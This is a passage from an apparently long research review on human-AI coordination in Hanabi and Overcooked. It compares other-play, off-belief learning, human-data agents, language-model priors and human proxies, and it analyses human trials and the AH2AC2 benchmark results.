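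Ordinary Q-learning finds strategies that score just as well but connect numbers to balls arbitrarily. Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used a language model with 6 billion parameters to compute the prior. All ten training runs then arrived at the natural strategy. The instruction doesn't mention stopping, and the language model couldn't work out when to stop, so the agents learned this from the rewards.

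For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions. One told the agent to play the cards its partner had identified with a colour hint, and otherwise allowed it to give colour hints of its own. The other reversed the roles of colours and numbers. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, received only the instruction and the partner's last move, and answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I play my card at position 'A'?" The researchers could store the answers before training, so the model's fees for the whole project came to about $200.

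At the start of training, an approved action has an advantage of 0.15 points over a rejected one. Hu and Sadigh halved λ four times during training, which reduced the advantage to less than 0.01. This is why the prior could steer the agents without lowering their scores much. The two instructed Q-learning agents scored 23.78 and 23.92 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 23.96 without an instruction, and each relied mainly on the kind of hint its instruction called for.

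Ten people then each played three games in random order. They played one with the uninstructed agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. A game scored zero if the team lost all its lives.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
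| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column follows from the other two. Teams that kept a life scored about the same with every partner, so nearly all the gain came from losing fewer games. People did no better with the instructed agent than with the uninstructed one until they had read the instruction. In this trial, the instruction helped mainly by telling people which convention the agent used, rather than by giving the agent a human default. It's unclear how much of the gain depends on the training, because nobody read a description of the uninstructed agent before playing with it.

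The language model contributed no knowledge of Hanabi habits either, since a simple program that Hu and Sadigh wrote to follow the instructions directly gave identical answers. Using the model meant they didn't have to write such a program for each new instruction. With a shorter, vaguer instruction, about 3% of the model's answers were wrong, but training still produced nearly the same agents. Randomly reversing 10% to 15% of the answers did no noticeable damage.

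A language model can also introduce unintended preferences. Hu and Sadigh labelled the positions in a hand with letters, because a model might otherwise connect the third card with rank 3. They also used only the model's yes or no answers, because its exact probabilities favoured some positions for no good reason.

### Hints that resemble what they refer to

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* that people often connect an action with whatever resembles it. For example, a customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper can wave a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries. Most agents can't make this connection because their networks treat actions as numbered items with no properties.

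In their hint-guess game, each player holds five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C, and both players see all the cards. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target, then shows the guesser one of the hinter's own cards. Both earn a point if the guesser then picks a card matching the target.

If the target is 2B and the hinter also has a 2B, the choice is easy. It is harder when the hinter has 1B and 3C and the guesser has 1B and 2A. A hinter who wanted the guesser to pick 1B would show 1B, so showing 3C should mean 2A, even though 3C and 2A have nothing in common.

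Ma and colleagues trained networks of several designs by self-play. Most designs did about as well as chance when paired with agents from other training runs. The exception was a design that takes the features of each possible action as input, along with the features of the cards, and compares them using attention. In its simplest form, attention multiplies two descriptions feature by feature and adds up the results. The sum is 2 for two 2Bs, 1 for 2B and 2A, and 0 for 2B and 3C, so the network can easily measure how similar two cards are.

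These agents fell into two groups, one that showed the card most like the target and one that showed the card least like it. Agents coordinated almost perfectly with partners from their own group and scored close to zero with partners from the other. Renaming the numbers or the letters changes neither rule, so other-play would not favor either. This is like the choice between repeating and switching in the two-lever game.

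Ma and colleagues report that agents with this design reached human-level performance when paired with people, without training on human data. The design makes it easy for an agent to use resemblance, but it doesn't determine whether the agent will prefer similar or dissimilar cards, so a designer still has to choose between the two groups. The agents that preferred similar cards scored higher with one another on average, which is one reason to choose them without consulting people. But in another game, the higher-scoring group might not be the one that people understand.

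### Following a partner's attention

Sometimes no option resembles the signal, and no convention picks one out. Two strangers who must choose the same one of five cards can still succeed by watching each other's eyes. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduces a method, MATE, that gives agents a substitute for eye contact. It adds three things to a standard training algorithm:

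- **Random relabelling.** Each agent sees the task under its own relabelling, as in other-play.
- **A view of the partner's attention.** The network gives weights to different parts of the image it receives. Each agent sees the map of its partner's weights from the previous step, translated into its own view.
- **A reason to look where the partner will look.** During training, a detector lists the relevant objects, such as the cards. An extra term in the training loss rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner attends to, now or soon afterwards.

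The sooner the partner attends to an object, the more weight it gets. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an apple the partner looks at now has a weight of 1, and one the partner looks at two steps later has a weight of 0.81. After the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the agent should give the first apple about 55% of its attention and the second about 45%.

The researchers tested this on three tasks. In the Card Alignment Game, two agents have seven steps to attend to five cards, then each privately picks one. They earn a point if they pick the same card. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples on a 12-by-12 grid, and both must go to an apple to pick it up. In the third task, a kitchen from OvercookedV2, only one cook can see the recipe. The table gives average scores for agents paired with their own copies, then with agents from other runs.

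| Training | Card Alignment Game | Level-Based Foraging | OvercookedV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | perfect, chance | 0.356, 0.229 | 167.6, 104.2 |
| MATE | 0.872, 0.823 | 0.460, 0.446 | 143.3, 132.2 |

In the kitchen, other-play scored 116.8 with agents from other runs, and training with a strong bonus for randomness scored 125.3. MATE's lead over the randomness bonus is smaller than the uncertainty of about 14 points in that method's score. The kitchen also limits how much attention can help, because the cooks' fields of view overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps.

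The card game gives the clearest result, but the comparison isn't quite even. Other-play agents can't see anything their partner does before the final choice, so they have to guess. MATE agents can see each other's attention, which amounts to a channel of communication. The channel alone isn't enough, because agents that had it but trained without the extra training term did no better than chance. Without the relabelling, agents went back to private codes, which worked perfectly with their own copies but no better than chance with other agents.

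Nobody checked whether MATE's attention resembles human attention. The detector determines which objects count, so they are salient because the designers consider them relevant to the task. In the card game, all five cards count equally, and the agents choose one by following each other. All the partners were AI agents. A human partner would need some way to see where the network is attending, and the agent would need to track the person's gaze. If the person looked at a card for some other reason, such as its bright colour, the agent might follow their gaze to a card they did not intend to choose.

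### What each source costs

The painted levers make it easier to compare these methods, because the rules alone can't single out the red lever.

| Source | What the designers supply | Would the agent pull the red lever? |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices | Questionnaires or about 3,000 online games, plus rules for scoring options | Yes, if the rules score colour and people choose red |
| Records of play | More than 100,000 games for two-player Hanabi | Yes, if the records include painted levers |
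| Instructions | A few sentences and access to a language model | Only if somebody writes "pull the red lever" |
| Resemblance | A description of actions and observations in the same terms | Only if something else in the game is red and the agent matches like with like |
| Attention | An object detector for training and a view of the partner's attention | Only if the partners happen to attend to it |

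Records of play are the most expensive source and the hardest to share. Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of their games, partly to encourage methods that need less human data. The released games average more than 23 points, so a model trained to imitate them would have few examples of a team recovering from a bad start.

Choosing between two equally good conventions takes far less information than copying a whole game. To set the penalty in the coin puzzle, a designer needs to know only which side people say more often. If the true share for heads is 60%, about one in six random samples of ten people will have a majority for tails, compared with about one in sixty samples of 100. Hu and Sadigh's agents tolerated wrong answers for a similar reason, since the prior only had to favour the right convention overall. A designer who already knows which conventions are in question could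 therefore ask a hundred people about each choice instead of collecting thousands of games. Cloning is most useful when the designer doesn't know which conventions to ask about, such as the hints in the Hanab Live records that point to untouched cards.

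## Trials with people as partners

In Hu and Sadigh's trial with ten people, participants coordinated much better after reading which convention their partner used. In the trials below, participants usually knew nothing about their partner beforehand, so they had to work out the agent's habits during play.

### Other-play against self-play

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with people in the 2020 paper that introduced it. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order. Because some decks are much harder than others, the researchers used each of 20 decks twice, with a different person and a different agent each time.

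| Partner | Average score | Games in which the team lost all its lives | Decks on which this partner did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play agent | 15.75 | 9 of 20 | 15 |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 17 of 20 | 3 |

The two agents tied on the other two decks. If the agents were equally good, a result this lopsided in favour of other-play would occur about four times in a thousand.

In this trial, teams that lost all their lives kept their points. If those games had scored zero, the average would have been at most 13.75 with the other-play agent and at most 3.75 with the self-play agent.

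The gap between self-play and other-play was much larger with people than in cross-play. The self-play agent came from an earlier project and had learned the auxiliary task of predicting which cards are playable. It averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from different random seeds, about a point less than other-play agents with the same auxiliary task averaged with each other. With people, it scored 6.6 points lower than the other-play agent.

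### What beating a self-play agent leaves open

Hu and colleagues asked whether human strategies in Hanabi have something in common with other-play. Comparing an other-play agent with a self-play agent can't answer this, because an agent may do better with people just by dropping its private codes, without learning any convention that people use.

The painted levers show why. Suppose, as before, that 60% of people pull the red lever, 20% pull the 0.9 lever, and the other 20% spread out over the eight remaining levers. A self-play agent that settles at random on one of the nine full-paying levers earns 0.09 on average, and the other-play agent earns 0.18. A trial with these two agents would show that other-play earns twice as much with people, although most people pulled a lever that it never pulls. The trial would need a third agent that pulled red, and earned 0.6, to show how much more an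 agent could earn.

The Hanabi trial had no such third partner. An agent trained on human games or another member of the club could have filled the role. An agent that reads hints only literally would also have helped, because it has neither private codes nor human conventions. If it had done as well as the other-play agent, that agent's gain would probably have come from having no private codes.

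Hu and colleagues' other-play agent uses colour hints to protect cards. They considered this untypical of seasoned players but easy to understand. Someone with no fixed reading of colour hints would probably understand it easily, but an H-Group player usually takes a colour hint to mean "play", so the same hint could make the team lose a life.

### Similar scores but different ratings

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, which follows rules that the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer wrote by hand. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, since its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

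The 29 participants each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order. After every game, participants rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" from 1 to 7. At the end they compared the two agents directly on eight questions.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents, but there were too few people to show that the agents were equally good. One person's totals over three games differed by 57 points between the agents, out of a possible 75. Among the five people with the largest differences, four did better with the other-play agent.

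The ratings were much less mixed, with people favouring SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted more and understood better, and which understood them better. They were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort. Comments suggested that some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. One person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

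Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. They may have credited the good scores to their own efforts to work around the agent, though the trial didn't test this.

Siu and colleagues also collected earlier results with people, in which two rule-based agents that followed the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation averaged about 15 points with hundreds of participants. This was close to the other-play agent's 15.75 in the 2020 trial, but the conditions differed too much to rank the agents. *The Convention Gap* (2026) recounts that in one of those earlier studies, 41% of the people who played with the agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24% for a baseline that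 did not use such principles.

### An agent built from human games

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, learned the human defaults from records of play. They trained a model to imitate human players on about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, without filtering out weak players. The model predicted 64% of the moves in games it had not seen and scored 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself.

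They also borrowed from other-play. Each time a record entered training, the program renamed its five colours at random. Unlike other-play, it used the same names for both partners' cards and hints throughout the record. The renaming therefore preserved conventions in the records, such as "a colour hint means play", and would have removed only a preference for a particular colour.

The researchers then built an agent called piKL3 in three steps:

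1. **Model players of different strengths.** Before each move, a program estimates the points that would follow each option and weighs them against the clone's probabilities, using the formula that Hu and Sadigh applied to their prior. If the clone gives one move twice the probability of another, the less likely move must be worth 0.7 points more when λ is 1, and 6.9 points more when λ is 10. A high λ therefore corrects only costly mistakes. The researchers generated 250,000 games with values of λ around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained a new model of human play on them.
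2. **Train a partner for this model.** The new agent learns to score well with the model, but the same formula, with λ at 0.1, keeps it close to human moves when the options are nearly equal in value.
3. **Search during real games.** In positions unlike those in training, a network can choose disastrously. The agent therefore simulates each option a short way ahead before it moves, and departs from its learned policy only if the gain is large.

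Hu, Wu and colleagues compared piKL3 with an ordinary best response to the original clone. The best response scored 23.19 with the clone, which is suspiciously high given that the clone scores only 19.72 with itself. They thought the best response might have learned to exploit flaws in the clone that no person would share.

Fifty-six people recruited through forums, social media and Discord channels for Hanabi players took part in the first trial. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the simpler agent and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours, in random order. Everyone had a random username, chat was off, and the agents waited before moving, so that participants couldn't easily tell who was a program. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

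The averages were 17.18 with piKL3, 16.73 with the simpler agent and 14.54 with the human experts. The half-point difference between the agents could easily be due to chance. piKL3's 2.6-point lead over the experts is also uncertain, since each average has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5.

In a second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and always knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the simpler agent. They reached a perfect 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the simpler agent. Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 for average scores and 0.058 for perfect games).

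Neither trial included an agent trained without human data. Hu, Wu and colleagues considered the comparison unfair, because such agents scored around 16 with a slightly stronger clone, while their own two agents scored around 23. Leaving these agents out was a reasonable choice on a limited budget, but it means the claim that human data helps agents play with people rests on results with a simulated partner.

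### Beginners and experts

The participants in the first 2022 trial classed their own skill, and their scores differ sharply by level:

| Participants | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

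Expert participants did best with human experts. Their scores varied so little that none of those 14 games can have ended in a zero. The beginners and intermediate players did best with the agents. Together, these 40 people averaged 12.3 with human experts, 17.5 with the simpler agent and 16.8 with piKL3.

The beginners' weak play alone can't explain this, because the same people scored higher with the agents. A more likely reason is that experts follow a system when they give and read hints. Hu, Wu and colleagues point out that experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and that experienced players can quickly tell which one a partner is using. A beginner can't, and may take a hint at face value when the expert meant something else.

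Like agents trained by self-play, the experts coordinate very well with partners who learned the same conventions and much less well with others. Anyone can learn the expert system from the H-Group's documents, but it is of little use with a partner who hasn't read them.

The clone's records came from a broader and less expert population, so they supplied that population's defaults. This probably helps explain why agents built on them suited players in the middle of the skill range. Compared with a human partner, the agents did worst with experts, who tend to play on other sites.

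Siu and colleagues found a related split in how people rated the other-play agent. They compared 19 participants who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 with the 10 who rated it 5 or lower. The experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The less experienced players rated it and SmartBot about the same. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot.

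Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. An expert who has spent years learning what hints mean has more expectations that an agent can violate than a beginner. Hanabi players also usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, whereas other-play assumes a partner who has prepared to play with strangers.

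This fits the 2020 result too, since those club members were not experts and may have had few fixed expectations. The trials' results agree, but the evidence is thin. Participants rated their own skill, the groups were small, and "less experienced" in the 2021 trial included people who considered themselves fairly experienced. The 2021 scores also don't show the split. Experience had a correlation of 0.25 with the score in games with SmartBot and 0.19 with the other-play agent, a difference too small to show that skill helped experts less with one than with the other.

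Experts can also learn an agent's habits. In the repeated games of 2022, they averaged 21.21 with the simpler agent, over four points more than experts had scored with it in a single game. The two groups of experts differed, and those in the repeated games knew which agent they were playing with, so practice may not explain the whole gain. If it explains much of it, a trial of one game per partner understates how well experts can work with an agent that follows consistent but unfamiliar conventions.

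### Trials since then

Off-belief learning has also been tested with people. Meta AI made an early, informal claim in *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* that many Hanabi players found agents trained this way more intuitive than earlier ones, though the tests described there used a human proxy.

Four of the researchers from the 2021 trial later ran a much larger one with 241 people, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. The partners included off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4, other-play agents, rule-based programs and agents trained with Any-Play, a method that exposes an agent to many styles of play. People gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings for teamwork. They rated the other-play agents low and scored fewer points with them than with the off-belief agents.

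This is the best evidence that a method can do well with people without using any human data. Off-belief agents start from the literal content of hints, which every player knows from the rules. That should suit people without a convention system, and most of these participants probably had none, since only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity at 4 or more. The result is weaker evidence about experts, for whom hints mean much more than their literal content.

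No agent trained on human records was available for that trial, and the 2022 trial included only such agents. Nobody seems to have made the main comparison, which would pair the same people with both a symmetry-trained partner and one trained on human play. Comparing scores across trials is unsafe because scoring and skill differ.

Other recent trials don't fill this gap. In one of the three studies in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with an agent that had learned by playing with Piers. Neither agent was trained on symmetries, and both had some human influence because Piers's rules came from human play.

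Several trials use Overcooked, where partners can watch each other move. Some of its conventions are like choosing which side of the road to drive on. For example, two cooks can go round a ring-shaped kitchen in either direction as long as they don't meet head-on. *CooT* (2025) tested four agents with 36 people in such a kitchen. One was a clone of human play, and two had trained without human records. The fourth, CooT, adjusts to its current partner using the record of their earlier play. It received the highest ratings for collaboration, and 18 of the 36 people preferred it to the other three. A person who walks clockwise shows the agent which way to go, so it doesn't need to know in advance what most people do.

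*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) also reports trials with people in two Overcooked kitchens, with a seven-item questionnaire after every game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a method that trains agents with a variety of imperfect partners, and tests it with human proxies and with 40 people. Agents generally scored lower with people than with AI partners, which the researchers attribute to differences in people's experience of the game. They drew the agents for each method from five training runs. This improves on the 2020 trial, which used a single agent for each method, because separate runs of the same method can learn quite different habits.

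Dizdarević and colleagues use proxies in their challenge, but say that validating them ultimately requires direct play with people. Cross-play rankings also need to be checked in play with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a control game alone and with each of four kinds of agent. The researchers will compare the agents relative to each person's own baseline, so differences in skill should distort the ranking less than they would if separate groups played with separate agents.

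## Measuring whether an agent plays as people expect

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents with human proxies instead. What the test shows depends on whether they count the points the pair scores, check how well the agent predicts people's moves, or look at whether it follows the same conventions as people.

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose, as before, that 60% of people pull the red lever, 20% pull the 0.9 lever, and the other 20% are spread evenly over the remaining eight. The table compares four agents that play once with these people. Prediction loss is the behavioural cloning penalty, averaged over these people.

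| Agent | Average points with people | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls red 99% of the time | 0.59 | 2.73 |
| Pulls each lever as often as people do | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| Pulls the 0.9 lever 99% of the time | 0.18 | 5.44 |
| Pulls at random | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The agent that earns the most predicts people's choices worse than an agent that pulls levers at random. It puts almost all its probability on red, so it incurs a large penalty for the 40% of people who pull another lever. The agent that copies people's frequencies predicts them best but earns about a third less, because it pulls the wrong lever as often as they do. Red is the most likely choice for both the highest earner and the copying agent, so they follow the same convention.

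### A shared test with simulated people

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025) measures the first two of these in Hanabi. Its human proxies are the agents that Dizdarević and colleagues built by cloning play from more than 100,000 Hanab Live games and refining the clones with a human-data penalty. There are two proxies for each number of players. Researchers must register an experiment in advance, and their agent then plays a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies for each number of players. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, so nobody can train an agent against them.

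In an optional second part, the agent sees what a player had seen at each point in a human game that is not public, and predicts the player's next move. These are the two-player results:

| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games only | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
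| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone refined with the human-data penalty | Released games only | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Released games only | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | More than 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |
| The proxies themselves | More than 100,000 | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |

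Fictitious co-play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier versions of them.

Off-belief learning used no human data, yet it beat every agent that had access only to the released games. A best response to a clone trained on the full data scored only about 1.5 points more than off-belief learning. Off-belief learning's strong performance is plausible given the earlier comparison with Hanab Live players, in which off-belief agents, like the players, had learned to treat a colour hint as "play this".

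The rows differ in more than the training method. The off-belief agent was already trained in an earlier project. The agents trained by other-play, by plain self-play and as best responses used networks without memory, while the clones had memory. Other-play's results depend heavily on the underlying algorithm, as its cross-play scores showed, so its row here describes one implementation.

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, in 100 games with each of two prompts. It averaged 5.43 points when it received only the state of the game and 9.91 when the prompt also described the H-Group conventions. The median score was zero with both prompts. With three players it averaged 14.38 and 14.62, more than any other entry in that setting, which did not include off-belief learning. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are weak evidence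 of what language models can do now.

A December 2025 copy of the blog for the challenge (AH2AC2) lists only these initial results. Later entries go onto the public leaderboard automatically, so the ranking may have changed.

### Why the best partner can be a poor predictor

Among the three agents trained on the released human games, those that predicted people's moves better scored lower. On the held-out games, the clone's top-ranked move matched the person's actual move 46% of the time, the refined clone's 40%, and the best response's 25%. Their average scores with the proxies were 2.12, 12.76 and 19.41, respectively.

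The clone scores badly because its errors in live play lead to more errors. In the prediction task, each position comes from a real game, so a wrong guess on one turn doesn't affect the next.

The best response can score well and still predict people's moves poorly. Suppose two moves are equally good and people choose each half the time. An agent that gives them equal probability has a loss of 0.69. One that almost always plays the first move and gives the second a probability of 0.0001 has an average loss of about 4.6, although it may score just as many points. Guessing evenly among the 20 possible moves gives a loss of 3.0, so the best response's loss of 10.82 means that it often put nearly all its probability on a move the person didn't make.

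A low prediction loss is therefore evidence that an agent has learned people's habits. A high loss doesn't show that people would find the agent a bad partner, because some of the loss comes from choices between moves that a partner would accept equally.

### Half the games at 19 points and a mean of 14

Other-play's mean score is five points below its median. Half of its games scored at least 19, so the other half must have averaged less than 9. Hanabi games that run to the end of the deck seldom score that low, so the team probably lost all its lives in many of the low-scoring games, which the challenge scores as zero. If the games in which it kept at least one life averaged 20 or 21 points, the team lost about a third of all its games.

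Fictitious co-play has almost the same mean as other-play but a lower median, 16, so it probably lost fewer games and scored less in the rest. Other-play's median is only one point below that of the best response to a clone.

Such a split could come from conventions that usually agree but sometimes clash. One possible clash is over colour hints, which agents trained with other-play tend to use to protect cards. The proxies may treat those hints as signals to play the cards. Testing this would require going through the lost games.

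Other-play's average of 15.75 with people in the 2020 trial by Hu and colleagues can't be compared with its average of 13.91 with proxies. Teams in the 2020 trial kept their points after losing all their lives. Scoring those lost games as zero wouldn't make the averages comparable, because the agents, decks and partners were also different.

The rule for scoring lost games can also change which agent looks better. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) says the game is strictly harder when a loss scores zero. Suppose one agent loses 30% of its games with 12 points and averages 21 in the others, while a second never loses and averages 17. If teams keep their points after a loss, the first agent has the higher average, 18.3 to 17. If lost games score zero, the second does, 17 to 14.7. Reporting the share of lost games, along with the average points in lost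 games and in the others, would let readers apply either rule.

### How human are the proxies?

Among other checks, Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies' moves with people's. On held-out two-player games, a proxy's top-ranked move matched the person's 63% of the time, and the person's move was among its top four 95% of the time. With three players, the top-ranked move matched about 44% of the time.

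They also compared two statistics of play. The first is the average share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that the player knows when playing it. It was 0.44 in the two-player records and 0.43 and 0.44 for the two proxies. The second is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available. It was 0.47 in the records and 0.45 and 0.48 for the proxies.

Two agents can have the same statistics and still follow different conventions. Suppose a colour hint touches two cards, and one agent always plays the left one while another always plays the right one. Both know one attribute of the card they play, and both can give the same number of hints, so their statistics are the same. If they play together, each will regularly play the wrong card.

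The proxies' scores with the original clones are better evidence. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies, so the extra training kept the clone's conventions and corrected many of its mistakes. An agent that started from the same clone but trained without the penalty failed this check, averaging only 6.93 with two proxies.

In two-player games, the researchers varied the weight on the penalty from 0 to 0.7. With no penalty, the agent lost none of 5,000 games played with itself, but it predicted only 33% of human moves and coordinated badly with the clone. At a weight of 0.13, the agent had the best self-play average, 23.42, and predicted about 61% of human moves. At 0.7, it predicted 67% but lost 113 of the 5,000 games. Self-play scores alone would not have shown that the first agent had abandoned human conventions.

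The only direct check of conventions covers one game. The researchers judged that 58 of its 66 moves (88%) followed the H-Group's rules. They counted one move as correct although it must have lost the players a life. A proxy had given a hint that wrongly signalled "play", and its partner followed the convention by playing a useless green 1. The failures they counted included three turns in a row on which a proxy did not play a blue 3 that its partner had told it to play.

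All of these checks compare the proxies with the records they came from, or with clones of those records, so they can't show how well the proxies represent people outside Hanab Live. Dizdarević and colleagues say that all the games follow H-Group conventions, but that players combine these in different ways. An agent that had mastered Referential Sieve would probably do badly in the challenge, even though it would suit the people who use that system.

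The records also apparently contain no games that ended with a score of zero, since the lowest score in the full collection is 1. The proxies were therefore trained on few examples of how people react when a partner's mistakes are about to lose the game, which is a common situation with an incompatible agent. The researchers also shuffled the colours when they trained the clones. This is a reasonable way to improve the clones, but it keeps any human preference for a colour from passing into the proxies, so the challenge can't test other-play's assumption that people treat the colours as alike.

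Similar doubts arose earlier about the cooking game Overcooked. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) reports the criticism that proxies cloned from human play don't represent the diversity of human behaviour. Another risk is that an agent and its test partner learn from the same people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues divided their human games into two sets, trained one clone on each, and kept the second clone for testing. The best response to a clone of the full Hanabi data shared its source data with the test proxies, so its score of 22.59 may partly reflect quirks in those records.

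No published test has yet had people play with the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues propose a trial that would compare the scores and participants' experience when people play with the proxies and when they play with other people.

### Which conventions a clone keeps

In an appendix to their 2026 study, Fukushima and Puphal tested whether cloning preserves individual conventions. They used the same procedure to train one clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games and another on 1,700 games between level 5 off-belief agents. They registered their predictions beforehand.

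Both clones were so weak that they lost nearly every game with copies of themselves. The researchers therefore paired each clone with a level 5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays. For those plays, they calculated the convention gap, which is the success rate minus the rate predicted from the literal information, in percentage points.

The human clone kept the most common convention. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint had touched it, its gap was +59.9 points, compared with +56.8 for level 5 agents. It did not keep the rarer ones:

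| The player plays a card that... | People with people | Human clone with level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a colour hint has just passed over, touching another | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| a number hint has just passed over, touching another | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| no hint has touched (newest card) | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| no hint has touched (older card) | +43.2 | −17.6 |

A negative gap means the plays failed more often than the literal information predicted. When the clone played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes make such plays but not when they make them. Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to how rare these plays are, since each of the last two kinds makes up only about 1% of plays in the released games.

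The choice of partner makes this result harder to interpret. Level 5 agents hardly ever use a hint to point to a card it doesn't touch, so a clone that had learned the human convention perfectly would still misread many of their hints. The second clone did better with this partner, scoring +2.6 on untouched newest cards, but it had learned from level 5 games, which contain the same kind of hints. A fairer test would put an experienced Hanab Live player in the clone's seat, or pair the clone with a partner that gives hints as people do.

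The challenge's own proxies may also have kept more of their source's play than this clone did. They learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then improved through self-play. In the test of level 5 clones, increasing the training games from 1,858 to 20,000 raised the correlation between the clone's pattern of gaps and its source's from 0.84 to 0.97.

The challenge's published checks can't show whether the proxies still make plays on cards that a hint has just passed over. These make up about 1.9% of plays in the released games. If the proxies made none of them, the average share of attributes known would change by less than 0.02, which is too little to notice when the proxies already differ by 0.01. The organisers could find out by calculating the convention gap for the proxies' own games, separately for each kind of play.

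### Testing expectations directly

The challenge's prediction task tests whether an agent can predict people. Measuring whether an agent plays as people expect requires people to predict the agent, because an agent could model people perfectly and still surprise them.

A test could start from single positions in which different conventions lead to different moves. One example is Bob's hand after the 5 hint, when a blue hint makes an H-Group player play slot 4 and other players play slot 3. One group of people would say what they would do in Bob's place. A second group from the same population would see his cards and say what they expect him to do. Suppose 70% of the first group play slot 3 and 30% play slot 4. Two people drawn at random from that group would choose the same slot 58% of the time, which is the coordination index for that position. An agent that always plays slot 3 would agree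 with 70% of the group, and one that always plays slot 4 would agree with 30%. The second group's answers would show whether people also expect the agent's move.

*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) is a partial precedent. It has language models state what they infer from hints during five-player games, and scores those statements separately from the game. A test of expectations would ask people for such statements too.

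The second stage would be live play, organised as follows:

1. **Partners.** Each participant plays with another person from the same population, a symmetry-trained agent, an agent trained on human records, and a level 1 off-belief agent, which has no conventions. Each training method supplies agents from several runs.
2. **Conditions.** All partners use the same decks, and participants don't know who is a program. The order varies, as in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, where the human partner came either first or last and the two agents swapped places.
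3. **Predictions.** On some turns, participants write down the move they expect from their partner before they see it.
4. **Results.** The researchers report how often these predictions were right for each kind of play, along with the share of lost games and the average score in the rest.

Before the trial, the researchers would decide how close an agent must come to the human partner. They would separate the kinds of play because an average could hide a complete failure on the rare ones. Proxies would still be useful for choosing which agents to enter in the trial. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* used a human clone and other unfamiliar agents to select agents before testing them with people.

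If participants score as many points with the symmetry-trained agent as with a human partner but correctly predict its moves much less often, they have probably adapted to it, as the highest scorers with the other-play agent in the 2021 trial may have done. If they predict an agent's moves as well as a person's but lose more games with it, the agent follows the conventions they expect and needs to play better within them.

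## Differences between populations and the choice of which to match

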